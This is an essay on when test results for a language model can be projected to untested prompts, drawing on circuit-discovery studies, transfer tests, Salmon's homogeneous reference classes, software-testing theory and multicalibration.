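Here φ₁x means that x has the properties in the first group, and φx that x has a good many of the properties in the whole cluster. The arrow means "makes it probable that", and the square means that the whole statement would still have been true if circumstances had differed in various ways. The degree of probability and the range of circumstances depend on the science. A conservation biologist needs the traits of a species to stay together for decades, while someone studying evolution may need this to hold for much longer.

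This describes a projectible class more exactly than Boyd does, and it suits prompts well because it doesn't require a thing to keep its properties over time. But it's less helpful for finding such a class. The square covers circumstances that nobody has examined, so a tester who has seen the cluster on 1,000 prompts still needs some reason to expect it on the others. Goodman's problem started from this same need. A shared mechanism can be that reason, so it seems best to treat the mechanism as evidence for stability, which is what the tester wants.

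Researchers can also test for stability to some extent. In a *transfer test*, they find a circuit on one set of inputs and measure its faithfulness on another. If the circuit still reproduces the model's behavior when the wording or the topic changes, the mechanism is stable across that change.

### How neuroscientists split memory

Neuroscientists have long used the rule that different mechanisms mean different kinds. Craver (2004), in *Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting*, examines its most famous application. In the 1950s, surgeons treated the severe epilepsy of a patient known as H. M. by removing the hippocampus on both sides of his brain. Afterwards he could learn new skills but could no longer retain new facts or events. Researchers inferred that memory for skills and memory for facts depend on distinct mechanisms, and that "memory" therefore covers two kinds.

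Craver accepts this conclusion but not the general principle behind it. A person's two kidneys are separate mechanisms, and injury can destroy one and spare the other. But nobody concludes that there are two kinds of blood filtering, because the kidneys contain the same type of mechanism and do the same job. Memory for skills and memory for facts, by contrast, have different triggers, play different roles in a person's life, and appear at different stages of development. Craver argues that splitting a kind requires differences like these in addition to separate mechanisms. He also mentions a weakness in an earlier step of the argument, since some work suggests that damage can disrupt two abilities independently even when both depend on the same neural network.

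Researchers can disable the backup name movers in GPT-2 small separately from the ordinary name movers, but both copy the same name to the same place. A tester who wants to predict correct answers would gain nothing by putting the prompts the backups handle in a separate class, unless the backups make mistakes on prompts that the ordinary name movers would get right.

### One faithful circuit with two mechanisms in it

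To apply the merging half of the rule to networks, we need a sign that two groups of inputs share a mechanism. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) showed that the obvious sign, a single circuit that is faithful on both groups, is unreliable.

They used four tasks. Two were the indirect object task and sequence completion, in which the model continues a sequence by copying from its earlier occurrence. The others were addition and *entity binding*, where a prompt lists which object is in which box and the model has to name the object in one of the boxes. They measured faithfulness as

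f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅)),

where m is the average logit of the correct answer minus that of a wrong one, C is the circuit, G is the full model, and ∅ is the model with no part of the circuit left intact. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the full model, 0 means that it does no better than having no circuit, and a negative score means that it does worse.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the circuit for addition had a faithfulness score of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on entity binding. The circuit for entity binding scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition. Each circuit's low score on the other task is good evidence that the two tasks use different mechanisms. Rai and colleagues then ran the same procedure on an equal mixture of the two tasks and got a single circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, so it was at least as faithful on each task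 as the circuit found for that task alone.

The mixed circuit was mostly the two separate circuits combined. Of its connections, 28% occurred in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. Mixtures of other tasks gave similar results, as did experiments with GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba.

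This happens because such methods score each connection on each prompt by its estimated effect on the output, average the scores over all prompts, and keep the connections with the highest averages. Suppose a connection scores 1 on every addition prompt and 0 on every entity binding prompt. On an equal mixture of the two it averages 0.5, so it ranks above a connection that scores 0.1 on every prompt. No step in the procedure could reveal that the prompts fall into two groups.

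Averaging can also hide a mechanism altogether. A connection that scores 1 on 2% of the prompts and 0 on the rest averages 0.02, so the procedure may leave it out. Yet the model depends on it for those prompts, which may be the ones that matter most to a tester. Rai and colleagues warn that circuits may only partly recover mechanisms that few examples use.

These results weaken the case for using "handled by circuit C" as a basis for projection. The mixed circuit handles both additions and sentences about boxes. If testers ran 1,000 additions, found every answer correct, and forecast correct answers about boxes because one circuit handles both, they would be projecting over a gerrymandered class whose label makes it look like a real kind. In the extreme case, the whole network counts as a circuit, and it is perfectly faithful on every input. Faithfulness on two groups of inputs is therefore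 not enough to justify merging them, and the circuit must also be faithful on a group that wasn't used to find it.

### Different graphs for one computation

The opposite mistake is to split a class because its circuits look different. The evidence for such a split can seem convincing, as in the copying experiment by Bayat Makou and colleagues, where circuits for rare and common words had different connections.

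In the largest of the five Pythia models, the circuits for the rarest words kept 3.2% of the model's connections, and those for the most common words kept 2.5%. Overlap between two circuits was measured as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. It averaged 0.385 for two circuits from the same frequency band and 0.366 for two from different bands, a small but statistically reliable gap. The share of connections that appeared in all five conditions fell from 65.5% in the smallest model to 15.4% in the largest, which made it look as if larger models had developed more specialized circuits. The first transfer results also seemed consistent with specialization. In the largest model, circuits from the rarer half of the bands were correct on 92.1% of the prompts with more common words, but circuits from the more common half were correct on only 71.7% of the prompts with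 rarer words.

Further tests undermined this picture. Bayat Makou and colleagues started from the core of connections common to all five conditions, added the connections that they had labeled specific to one band, and measured how much accuracy rose on that band and on the other conditions. They defined

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the band itself.

If the added connections did something that only rare words need, the accuracy gain on the other conditions should be far smaller than the gain on the band itself. In the largest model, accuracy rose by 73.3 points on the other conditions and by 75.6 points on the band, a ratio of 0.97. Random sets of connections of the same size added about one point.

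They also ran interchange interventions, replacing the activations at the last position of one prompt with those from a prompt in another band. In the four larger models, the output then followed the second prompt at least 94% of the time. Swaps within a band succeeded at almost exactly the same rate.

The differences between the graphs seem to come mainly from the extraction algorithm, which removes connections one at a time. Where two routes through the network do the same job, the model needs only one of them, and a slight difference between prompts can decide which one the algorithm removes. When the researchers extracted three circuits from the same band of the largest model, only 21 to 27% of the connections appeared in all three. Circuits still worked about equally well on the prompts used for another extraction. Rai and colleagues mention that Chen and colleagues (2026) similarly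 showed that several circuits with little overlap can support the same task.

The shared core that recovered nearly all of the circuits' performance consisted of connections found in at least three of the five conditions. In the largest model, the connections common to all five recovered only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy. A researcher who kept only these connections would have discarded most of the shared mechanism and might have concluded that the bands had little in common.

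It is not surprising that the circuits for rare words did well on both rare and common words, since they were larger and contained most of the connections in the circuits for common words. The pattern did not hold on a second task, in which the model had to choose "is" or "are" to agree with a subject. The circuits for rare words were not consistently larger on that task, and in four of the five models the circuits for common words transferred better.

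### Would the tests have found a real difference?

A result like this is weak evidence if the tests could not have come out differently. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, and a cue at the start of the prompt set which rule applied. Under one rule, the model had to copy a token from earlier in the prompt. Under the other, it had to ignore everything after the cue except a final query token and give the answer it had memorized for that token in training.

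Seven of the models learned both rules. The researchers then checked for separate mechanisms as neurologists do, by looking for damage that spares one ability and destroys the other. In six of the seven, disabling attention heads impaired copying but not the memorized answers, and disabling MLPs did the reverse.

The procedure distinguished the two rules in these six models. Circuits from repeated extractions for the same rule worked almost perfectly on each other's prompts. Between the two rules, transfer efficiency was about −0.06, so the connections specific to one rule gave no benefit under the other. The graphs overlapped by an average of 0.79 within a rule and 0.21 between rules. Very low overlap may therefore be a useful warning, but the copying circuits in the largest Pythia model overlapped by less than 0.4 and did the same job.

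The control is artificial, and Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that their tests might still miss competing mechanisms that arise naturally in a large model. They varied only word frequency, in one family of models and on two simple tasks. Depending on the model, the copying tests could have missed advantages of up to about one to three percentage points. The algorithm also kept or removed each connection for all token positions at once, so the transfer test could not show whether two bands used the same connection at different positions.

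The models' answers did settle later for rare words (about 78 to 90% of the way through the layers) than for common ones (61 to 72%). This doesn't affect whether the full model copies correctly. But if a developer stopped the model after three quarters of its layers to save computation, copying would probably suffer more for rare words, and tests on common words would be a poor guide. Rare and common words may therefore belong in one class for predicting the full model's answers, but in two for predicting the answers of a model stopped early.

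### Transfer between variants of one task

Rai and colleagues ran transfer tests on a larger scale, within each of their four tasks. They wrote 32 variants that kept the task the same but changed its complexity, syntax or subject matter, for example by adding a third person to the indirect object task or replacing names with single letters. For each variant, they found a circuit in each model that could do the task, then tested that circuit on related variants.

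To decide whether the circuit for variant i transfers to variant j, they compared it with j's own circuit on j's test prompts:

shortfall = f(circuit j on prompts j) − f(circuit i on prompts j).

They counted a shortfall as a failure only if it was larger than the random variation they estimated by resampling the test prompts. The table gives the results for all 136 pairs of variants.

| Task | Transfer in both directions | In one direction only | In neither direction |
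|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The seven pairs in the last column are the clearest evidence that a single task can involve more than one mechanism, but they are rare. The resampling does not account for the possibility that a second run of the extraction would have yielded a different route, so a few failures might be accidents. But repeated extractions worked about equally well in the copying experiment, which suggests that such accidents are uncommon.

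Graph overlap would have been a poor substitute for these tests, because its median was nearly the same for pairs that transferred one way (0.55) and pairs that transferred both ways (0.54). The median for pairs that failed in both directions was lower, at 0.45.

Nearly two thirds of the pairs transferred in only one direction, and the rule about splitting and merging doesn't cover them. Rai and colleagues suggest that one mechanism may contain the other, or that the two may partly overlap. In one of their examples, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for adding two, but the circuit for two numbers failed on three. This may justify projecting in one direction, from three numbers to two. If adding three numbers uses everything that adding two uses and more, success on three is some reason to expect success on two, but success on two would leave part of the longer computation untested.

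Some differences are also gradual. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the researchers varied which of the listed entities the prompt asked about. The circuit for the first position had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that position and 0.27 on the eighth. Transfer and overlap both weakened steadily as the positions grew further apart. We could defend putting positions one and eight in different classes, but these results don't determine where between them to draw the line. Craver's point about convention therefore applies in a milder form, because the researcher has to choose how much loss of faithfulness to tolerate, much as Slater lets each science decide how much stability it needs.

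Researchers also need to make the transfer test strict enough that a circuit can fail it. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, including connections the algorithm did not select. When Bayat Makou and colleagues evaluated their strict core this way, its accuracy rose by 22 to 85 percentage points, depending on the model. A circuit tested this way may therefore pass on inputs that its selected connections alone cannot handle.

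### Circuits for single prompts

All these tests begin with groups that someone chose in advance, such as rare and common words, but a mechanism might divide the inputs in a way that nobody thought to test. One way to look for such divisions is to trace a circuit for each prompt separately and see which prompts have similar circuits.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, did this for the indirect object task. For each attention head that mattered, their method identified which earlier components made it attend where it did, and the directions in the residual stream along which those components sent the relevant information. They call this information *signals*. They then grouped the prompts by how many of these links their circuits shared.

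In GPT-2 small, the prompts fell into two groups according to the order of the names. The recipient comes first in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave" and second in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave". Wording made little difference. In Pythia-160M, the prompts were instead grouped by wording, and the groups were smaller and more numerous. The same task, with the same prompts, would therefore give different mechanism classes in the two models.

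GPT-2 small used the same name mover head for both groups, but the head received very different signals. When the recipient came second, earlier heads marked that name with a signal that an automated procedure described as "second item in a parallel pair". When the recipient came first, that signal could not work, and the head relied on more general cues about repetition and structure. If the descriptions are right, a component can keep its role while the steps that lead up to it change, so shared components do not prove a shared mechanism. Franco and colleagues caution that another language model judged the descriptions, which makes them suggestive at best.

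The researchers found a similar pattern in mGPT, a multilingual model that used many of the same components for indirect object prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. When they compared signals, however, the prompts separated first by name order and then by language, with some mixing of Spanish and Portuguese. Someone who grouped prompts by components would extend English test results to Spanish, but someone who grouped them by signals might not.

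We can't tell from the groups alone who would be right. As Bayat Makou and colleagues point out, this study did not test whether a circuit from one group would work on another. It also traced only prompts that the model answered correctly, so the groups can't be used to learn where the model fails. On ordinary prompts, GPT-2 small almost always ranks the correct name above the other one, so name order can have little effect on accuracy. The division might still matter for unusual prompts, such as those with a third name, where "second item in a pair" could pick out the wrong person.

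Rai and colleagues did compare groups of this type with transfer results. They recorded how strongly each connection contributed on each prompt, then used a standard algorithm to cluster the prompts by these patterns, without using information about which variant each prompt came from. They then found a circuit for each cluster. As a control, they also found circuits for random partitions of the prompts, because any division of a dataset will produce some differences between circuits.

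The clusters never mixed prompts from different tasks. But in GPT-2 small the algorithm divided two tasks into seven clusters, three of them for sequence completion, although every pair of sequence completion variants had transferred in both directions. At least some of those divisions probably don't help with prediction. For mixtures within a single task, choosing the number of clusters automatically split the prompts too finely, so the researchers set it to the number of variants they had written, which a tester with unlabeled prompts would not know.

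With this help, the method kept the two variants largely apart in all seven pairs that had failed to transfer in either direction. In four of the seven, the circuits were also clearly divided, each working on one variant and not the other, and in a fifth they were divided less clearly. Random partitions showed a division in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, the clusters were not consistently better than random ones. Clustering therefore found the largest differences, which a transfer test would also have found, and was unreliable for the rest.

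A cluster or an unusual graph is a good reason to run a transfer test, but isn't enough to justify splitting a class without one. The case for a split is strong when each group's circuit fails on the other group's inputs, while circuits repeatedly extracted from a single group keep working on that group. Testers should then stop using results from one group as evidence about the other, unless they have a reason that doesn't depend on a shared mechanism. When circuits transfer in both directions, testers can pool the results for the behavior in question, however different the graphs look. Splitting the class anyway would leave fewer tested inputs in each new class to support a prediction.

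## The reference class problem for a new input

Transfer tests help a tester decide which inputs to pool, but they don't settle which pool to base the forecast on when a new input belongs to several.

The logician John Venn described this difficulty in 1866, and the philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach gave it its standard form in 1949. Both held that a probability is the frequency of some attribute in a long series of cases, and a single case has no frequency. Someone who says that the next ball from an urn has a one-in-three chance of being red is therefore using the rate for a class of draws, and the next draw belongs to many classes with different rates.

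Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, borrow an example about a rodeo. Of the 1,000 people who attended, 10 paid. Nine of the 10 Boy Scouts there paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred was both a Boy Scout and a Canadian. The chance that he paid is 1% based on everyone who attended, 90% based on the scouts and 67% based on the Canadians. He was the only Canadian scout there, so there are no others to base an estimate on.

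In this case, the counts show that Alfred paid. Nine paying scouts and two paying Canadians make eleven, but only ten people paid, so one person must be both, and that can only be Alfred. If eleven people had paid, the counts would have left the question open. Rates can therefore leave out some of the evidence behind them, but the missing evidence will rarely give a tester the answer.

### The price of a narrow class

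Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, objected that narrowness and reliability conflict, because a narrower class usually contains fewer cases and so gives less reliable statistics. Reichenbach knew that his advice did not yield a unique answer. He regarded the probability of a single case as a convenient fiction, and thought the choice of class often depended on practical needs.

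A class can be too narrow. Buchholz (2023), in *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem*, discusses the American court case of Charles Shonubi, whom officers at a New York airport caught carrying 427.7 grams of heroin in 1991. He had made at least seven earlier smuggling trips, and his sentence depended on the total amount. The first estimate was the last load multiplied by eight, or about 3.4 kilograms. This used a reference class containing only Shonubi, and the resulting judgment was overturned for lack of "specific evidence". A later estimate used the loads of 117 Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport, but it was unclear why that class was better than all smugglers at the airport, or all Nigerian smugglers at any airport. Shonubi was also a toll collector, and using toll collectors as the class would have given an estimate of about zero.

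Nor can we always rank classes by narrowness. "Handled by circuit C" and "written in Portuguese" overlap, and neither contains the other.

For a tester, the price of narrowness is easy to calculate. If a model fails at rate p, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a perfect record leaves open at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

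A model that passes 3,000 tests without a failure has a failure rate below about 0.1%, if new inputs come from the same source as the tested ones. If the tester divides the tests into 30 mechanism classes of 100 each, every class still has a perfect record, but the bound for each is only about 3%. For all 30 bounds to hold together with 95% confidence, each has to rise to about 6%.

Dividing the prompts into classes does not throw evidence away, because the pooled bound applies only to the average over all the prompts. If one of the 30 classes failed 3% of the time and the others never did, the average would be 0.1%, so the pooled result does not rule out such a class. A user whose prompts all fell into that class would see failures at 30 times the pooled rate.

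The pooled bound also applies only if users send the 30 kinds of prompt in the same proportions as the tester did. In *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, a survey of software testing, Zhu, Hall and May call random testing "representative" only if the test inputs follow the distribution of actual use. If the proportions differ, the bounds for the separate classes may still hold, provided that the prompts within each class are similar to the tested ones. This advantage of dividing partly makes up for the looser bounds.

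### Homogeneous classes

Salmon wanted a rule for when to narrow a class and when to stop. Take a class A and a behavior B. A further property C is *statistically relevant* to B within A if

P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A),

that is, if the members of A that have C show B at a different rate from A as a whole. A class is *homogeneous* for B if no property divides it in a relevant way. Salmon's rule is to use the broadest homogeneous class to which the case belongs.

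His example is the chance that John Smith will be alive in ten years. An insurer should consider Smith's age, sex, occupation and health, because survival rates differ among 42-year-old American men, 42-year-old American steeplejacks, and 42-year-old American steeplejacks with advanced lung cancer. The insurer should ignore his eye color and license plate number. Dividing the steeplejacks by eye color would leave the rate the same in each group and halve the evidence for it.

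If the 30 mechanism classes all have the same failure rate, dividing them was a mistake of this type and the 0.1% bound applies to each, but if the rates differ, the mistake was pooling them. The perfect records are weak evidence about which is true. A class with a 1% failure rate has a 37% chance of passing 100 tests in a row, so several of the classes could easily have higher failure rates than the rest without the tester noticing.

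The definition must restrict what C can be. Salmon (1977) observes in *Objectively Homogeneous Reference Classes* that if C may be B itself, every mixed class divides into a part where the rate is 1 and a part where it is 0, so no mixed class is homogeneous. He therefore requires that we can select the cases with C without checking whether they have B. Following the logician Alonzo Church, he also requires that a definite procedure could compute the selection.

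This works reasonably well for dice and radioactive atoms, but it is harder to apply to a network. For a simple task such as addition, a program could run the network on any prompt, work out the right answer separately, and so pick out exactly the prompts that the network gets right, before any tester has seen an output. Salmon might well reply that this program only selects for B in disguise. But if the network always outputs its highest-scoring token, the text determines whether the answer is correct, so some property of the text, however complicated, separates the prompts it gets right from those it gets wrong in any mixed class. Salmon notes that determinists think everything in the world is determined in this way, and that for them a class is homogeneous only if all or none of its members show B. He disagreed with them about atoms, but he would have had to agree about such a network.

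For practical purposes he offers two weaker notions. A class is *epistemically homogeneous* if we suspect that some property divides it but don't know which, as when doctors cannot tell which streptococcus infections will respond to penicillin. It is *practically homogeneous* if we know the relevant property but finding out which cases have it is too much trouble. A tester can use these two notions. Strict homogeneity, as Roth and Tolbert point out, concerns every possible way of dividing a class, so nobody can confirm it with finite data.

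Homogeneous classes need not match classes of mechanisms. In a review, the statistician Cosma Shalizi explains Salmon's idea as grouping together all cases in which the outcome has the same probability. This definition puts two quite different circuits in the same group if each is right 90% of the time, but it splits a single circuit into two groups if it is right 99% of the time on short prompts and 80% of the time on long ones.

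Salmon admits that his rule sometimes gives two answers even when we know everything relevant. For example, draws from an urn might come in a non-random order, so that a quarter of the prime-numbered draws are red and three quarters of the even-numbered draws are. Both series may be homogeneous. Because 2 is the only even prime, the second draw is the only one in both series, and there is no frequency in a narrower class to decide between one quarter and three quarters.

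### What is the probability, and which one to act on

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, separates a metaphysical problem from an epistemological one. The metaphysical problem asks what the probability of a single event really is, if every class to which it belongs gives a different number. Hájek dissolves it by changing which notion of probability is basic. Textbooks usually start with unconditional probabilities and define a conditional one as a ratio,

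P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A).

Hájek treats conditional probability, P(B | A), as basic. On this view, a prompt can have a 99% chance of a correct answer given its mechanism and an 80% chance given its wording. The two figures don't conflict because they are conditional on different facts. There is no unconditional probability of a correct answer, and we don't need one.

There is still the epistemological problem of which of these conditional probabilities should guide a decision. Someone deciding whether to let a model answer a medical question, for example, has to act on one number.

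Treating probabilities as only degrees of belief doesn't solve the problem either. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, gives the example of a doctor estimating a patient's risk of a heart attack. If the doctor's beliefs only have to obey the laws of probability, the doctor may believe almost anything, just as someone could consistently give the sun a 99% chance of exploding tomorrow and a 1% chance of not exploding. If the beliefs must also fit the evidence, the doctor has to rely on rates for groups such as diabetics, smokers and athletes, and the patient may belong to all three.

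### A mechanism class against a wording class

Suppose a new prompt belongs to both a mechanism class and a class of prompts with similar wording, and the test records are as follows.

| Class | Tests | Correct | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same mechanism | 1,000 | 990 | 99% |
| Same wording | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Both | 3 | 3 | 100% |

The narrowest class is the overlap, but three passes leave open a failure rate of up to 63% at 95% confidence. The tester has to supplement them with one of the broader classes. A common Bayesian method is to treat the rate r of the broader class as if it came from a certain number of earlier tests in the overlap. If that number is ten, the forecast is

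(10r + 3) / (10 + 3).

The mechanism class gives 12.9/13, or about 99%, and the wording class gives 11/13, or about 85%. The tester has moved from frequencies to Bayesian inference but still has to choose a reference class, now to set the prior. The tester also chose the weight of ten. A weight of 100 would give forecasts of 99% and 81%.

More tests in the overlap would narrow the gap between the two forecasts. If every test passed, the gap after n tests would be 1.9/(10 + n), which is 15 percentage points for n = 3 and 1 point for n = 180. A tester who can write 177 more prompts with this wording that go through this mechanism should do so. Doctors rarely have that option, and testers don't always have it either, because the combination may be rare or the answers may be hard to check.

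All three tested prompts that belong to both classes passed, so the 20 failures in the wording class were all on prompts that the network handled by other mechanisms, and the 10 failures in the mechanism class were all on prompts with other wordings. Two explanations fit these counts. The wording may cause failures only because it usually sends a prompt through a less reliable mechanism, in which case 99% is the better forecast for a prompt that goes through the reliable one. Or the wording may make every mechanism less reliable, in which case the forecast should be lower. Three passes barely help to decide between these explanations, because three prompts would all pass about half the time even if the true pass rate were 80%.

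In the first case, philosophers say that the mechanism *screens off* the wording, meaning that once we know the mechanism, the wording makes no further difference to the rate. Roth and Tolbert recount an incident that shows how much this can matter. The historian John Hope Franklin, who was black, was walking through his club in Washington when a white woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Most of the club's attendants were black, and few of its members were. But all the attendants wore uniforms, and Franklin did not. Once someone had noticed his clothes, the rate of attendants among black people at the club had no bearing on whether he was one.

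Devanesan discusses cases where nobody knows whether anything is screened off. For example, a patient takes two drugs whose effects have been established only in separate trials. When the drugs are taken together, their effects might add up, cancel out or do harm. Devanesan concludes that without some estimate of the interaction, there is no degree of belief that a rational doctor should adopt. That seems a little too strict, because a doctor who has to decide can still think that some interactions are more likely than others, though the doctor can't work out which from the rates in the separate trials.

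There seems to be a general reason to choose a new input's reference class by the mechanism the network uses on it. Given a full description of the computation that produces the output, nothing else about the prompt should help predict a behavior that consists in the output alone, such as whether the model refuses. But whether an answer is correct also depends on what the right answer is.

### The same computation, right and wrong

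Suppose someone wants a program that doubles a number but mistakenly writes one that squares it. The program multiplies its input by itself and has no branches, so every input goes through the same steps. Its answer is right only when x² = 2x, which is true for 0 and 2. For 3, it returns 9 instead of 6. A tester who tried only 0 and 2, and knew for certain that all inputs share one mechanism, would have both premises of the schema for projection but would be wrong to conclude that the program doubles any other number.

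Software engineers dealt with this difficulty decades ago, because a natural way to test a program is to run one input along each path through it. Rapps and Weyuker (1985), in *Selecting Software Test Data Using Data Flow Information*, point out that the program may be right for one input on a path and wrong for another, so a test of the first will miss the error. They call the inputs on such a path "not revealing", a term that goes back to Weyuker and Ostrand (1980), in *Theories of Program Testing and the Application of Revealing Subdomains*. In a *revealing subdomain*, the program is either right for every input or wrong for every input, so a single test is enough to tell which.

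This is the all-or-none homogeneity that Salmon called trivial, but it would be very useful to a tester. If each of the 30 mechanism classes were known to be revealing for correctness, passing one test in each would prove that the model never fails on any of them. Without that knowledge, passing 3,000 tests, 100 in each class, still leaves a possible failure rate of 3% in each. Knowing the structure of a class can therefore be far more useful than running more tests, but the knowledge has to be about correctness, and knowing that inputs share a path doesn't provide it.

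Zhu and colleagues describe an earlier attempt, from 1975, to say when a rule for choosing tests would guarantee a correct program. A rule is *reliable* if all the sets of tests it permits give the same verdict. It is *valid* if, whenever the program is faulty, at least one permitted set would fail. Weyuker and Ostrand noticed that for any given program, every rule has at least one of these properties. If a rule is not valid, the program is faulty but every permitted set passes, so the sets all agree and the rule is reliable. For the squaring program, "test only 0 and 2" is reliable but useless. "Test at least one input on every path" is valid but not reliable, because a tester could satisfy it with 0 or with 3, which give different verdicts. If a rule had both properties, passing any set of tests it permits would guarantee that the program is correct, but no computable rule has both for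 every program.

Language models could easily behave like the squaring program. Suppose a model answers questions about capitals with a circuit that names the country's largest city. The model would be right for France and Japan and wrong for Australia and Turkey, although the circuit takes the same steps every time. The class of prompts that this circuit handles is homogeneous for the behavior "names the largest city" but not for "names the capital". To predict whether the model will answer correctly about a new country, a tester also needs to know whether that country's largest city is its capital.

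The wording of a prompt can matter in the same way. A circuit that retrieves the current capital and ignores the word "former" would give the same answer for "the capital of Brazil" and "the former capital of Brazil", and that answer would be right only for the first. So when the two classes conflict, a tester who is certain that the good mechanism handles the new prompt would still not be justified in forecasting 99%. The tester would also need some reason to think that the mechanism's answer is correct for this wording.

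The useful division of the squaring program's inputs depends on both what the program does and what someone wanted it to do. It puts 0 and 2 in one class and all other numbers in another, and both classes are revealing. Finding these classes means solving x² = 2x, which requires a description of the error. A tester who suspects a particular error can often find inputs that would expose it, but has no such guide without a specific suspicion.

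### Many forecasts at once

Developers release models to answer many prompts. Roth and Tolbert argue that the reference class problem becomes easier for someone who has to make many forecasts, even though it remains unsolved for each forecast.

A forecasting rule can give each prompt a probability that the language model will answer it correctly. The rule is *consistent* with a class, to within some tolerance ε, if its average forecast for the class differs from the actual success rate by at most ε. A rule can be consistent with many overlapping classes, which computer scientists call *multicalibration*. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues showed in 2018 how to achieve it from a finite sample. The required sample size grows only with the logarithm of the number of classes, though it also grows as the rarest class gets rarer. A tester can therefore demand a rule that is right on average for both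 mechanism classes and wording classes, instead of choosing between them.

Several rules may pass this test and still disagree. Roth and Tolbert's main point is that the disagreement itself supplies a new reference class. The procedure, which Roth and Tolbert developed with Scott Weinstein in 2023, runs as follows:

1. Collect the prompts on which the two rules differ by more than ε. Separate those where the first rule gives the higher forecast from those where the second does, and take the larger group.
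2. In this group the average forecasts differ by more than ε. Whatever the actual success rate is, at least one rule must miss it by more than ε/2.
3. Estimate the success rate from a sample of the group, and shift the forecasts of a rule that misses it.
4. Repeat until the rules differ by more than ε on no more than a fraction ε of all prompts.

The process has to end, because each correction lowers a rule's mean squared error by at least an amount proportional to ε³, and that error can't fall below zero. At the end, both rules are at least as accurate as they were at the start. Roth and Tolbert estimate that two fairly good rules would agree to within 5 percentage points on 95% of cases after at most about 800 rounds and 34,000 samples. These figures leave out constant factors, so they indicate only the rough scale.

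This result means that if two testers group prompts differently, one by mechanism and one by wording, their rules cannot both be well supported by the data and still disagree about a large share of prompts. This holds however many features the rules use, and whether or not anyone understands them.

It does much less for the prompt in the overlap. The two classes contain 1,097 different tests, of which 3, or about 0.3%, are in the overlap. With a tolerance of 5%, the rules may keep giving different forecasts for all such prompts. Requiring consistency with both classes hardly helps, because raising the forecast for the overlap from 80% to 99% changes the average by about 0.6 points for the wording class and by less than 0.1 for the mechanism class. Bringing ε down to the size of this overlap would take roughly 900 million samples, by the formula behind the estimate of 34,000. Writing 177 prompts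 for the overlap takes far less work, but the tester first has to realize that the overlap matters.

The rules can also agree without being informative. If a circuit is right on 60% of its prompts, two rules that both forecast 60% for every prompt are consistent and agree with each other, even though the model may always get some of those prompts right and others wrong.

The result assumes that the samples come from the same distribution as the cases to forecast, so it gives no guarantee for inputs unlike the tested ones. Suppose every sampled prompt is in English. The rules may agree on all of them and disagree about every prompt in Portuguese. The first step will not find this disagreement, because the sample contains no Portuguese prompts. Once someone collects Portuguese prompts and checks the answers, the procedure works for Portuguese too, but only because such prompts are now among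 the tested inputs.

### Can a deep network find the right class?

Buchholz is more optimistic about single predictions. In classical statistics, a model that uses many features is effectively using a very narrow reference class, and it tends to *overfit*, fitting accidents of the sample that do not recur in new cases. Large neural networks often avoid this. They can reproduce their training data perfectly and still predict new cases well, even when each example has more features than there are examples.

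Buchholz connects this to the older criteria, since the many features make the reference class narrow and the many examples make the statistics reliable. Training adjusts the weights until it cannot reduce the error further, so it should take every relevant feature into account. It also tends to favor simple solutions, in which irrelevant features have little or no weight. The network would then use all and only the relevant features, which is close to what Salmon meant by homogeneity. Someone who accepted this argument could train a second network to predict from the first one's activations whether an answer will be correct, and so use training to select the reference class.

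Even a perfect fit to the training data doesn't show that a network has found the relevant features, because networks can also fit data with random labels, where no feature is relevant. The evidence has to come from the network's performance on new cases.

Roth and Tolbert reject Buchholz's conclusion for another reason. Separately trained networks with the same accuracy often disagree about individual cases. If each had found the right class for each case, they would give the same forecasts. Buchholz could answer that the claim covers only some networks and some types of data, but a tester with two equally accurate forecasts for one prompt would still need a way to choose between them. The reconciliation procedure would help with disagreements that are common enough to sample, but not with a single odd prompt.

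Buchholz also names several limits. Training may stop at a solution that is not the best available. Many networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples. The link between training data and new cases depends on the assumption that both come from the same distribution.

That last assumption is hard to avoid for any method that works from success rates, including Salmon's. If every tested prompt is in English, the success rate for English prompts is the same as the rate for the whole sample, so the data contain no sign that language is relevant. They also contain no success rate for prompts in other languages. A network that learns from these data which features to use has the same limitation. To forecast an answer to the first Portuguese prompt, a tester needs another type of evidence. The activations may provide some, because a tester can check whether the usual circuit runs on that prompt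 without any graded answers in Portuguese.

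## Whether a new input belongs to the class, and what membership predicts

Checking whether the usual circuit runs on a new prompt takes work, and that work may reveal the output the tester wanted to predict. Biologists face a similar difficulty when they use animals to learn about people.

### The extrapolator's circle

Aflatoxins, poisons that some molds produce, cause cancer in rats, but researchers did not find the same effect in mice. Testing them on people would be unethical, so researchers had to work out whether people are more like rats or more like mice. To do that, they needed to know whether the mechanism that causes cancer in rats also operates in people. But anyone who knew everything about the mechanism in people would already know whether aflatoxins give people cancer, and would not need the rat experiments. The philosopher of science Daniel Steel calls this problem the *extrapolator's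 circle* in *Across the Boundaries* (2008).

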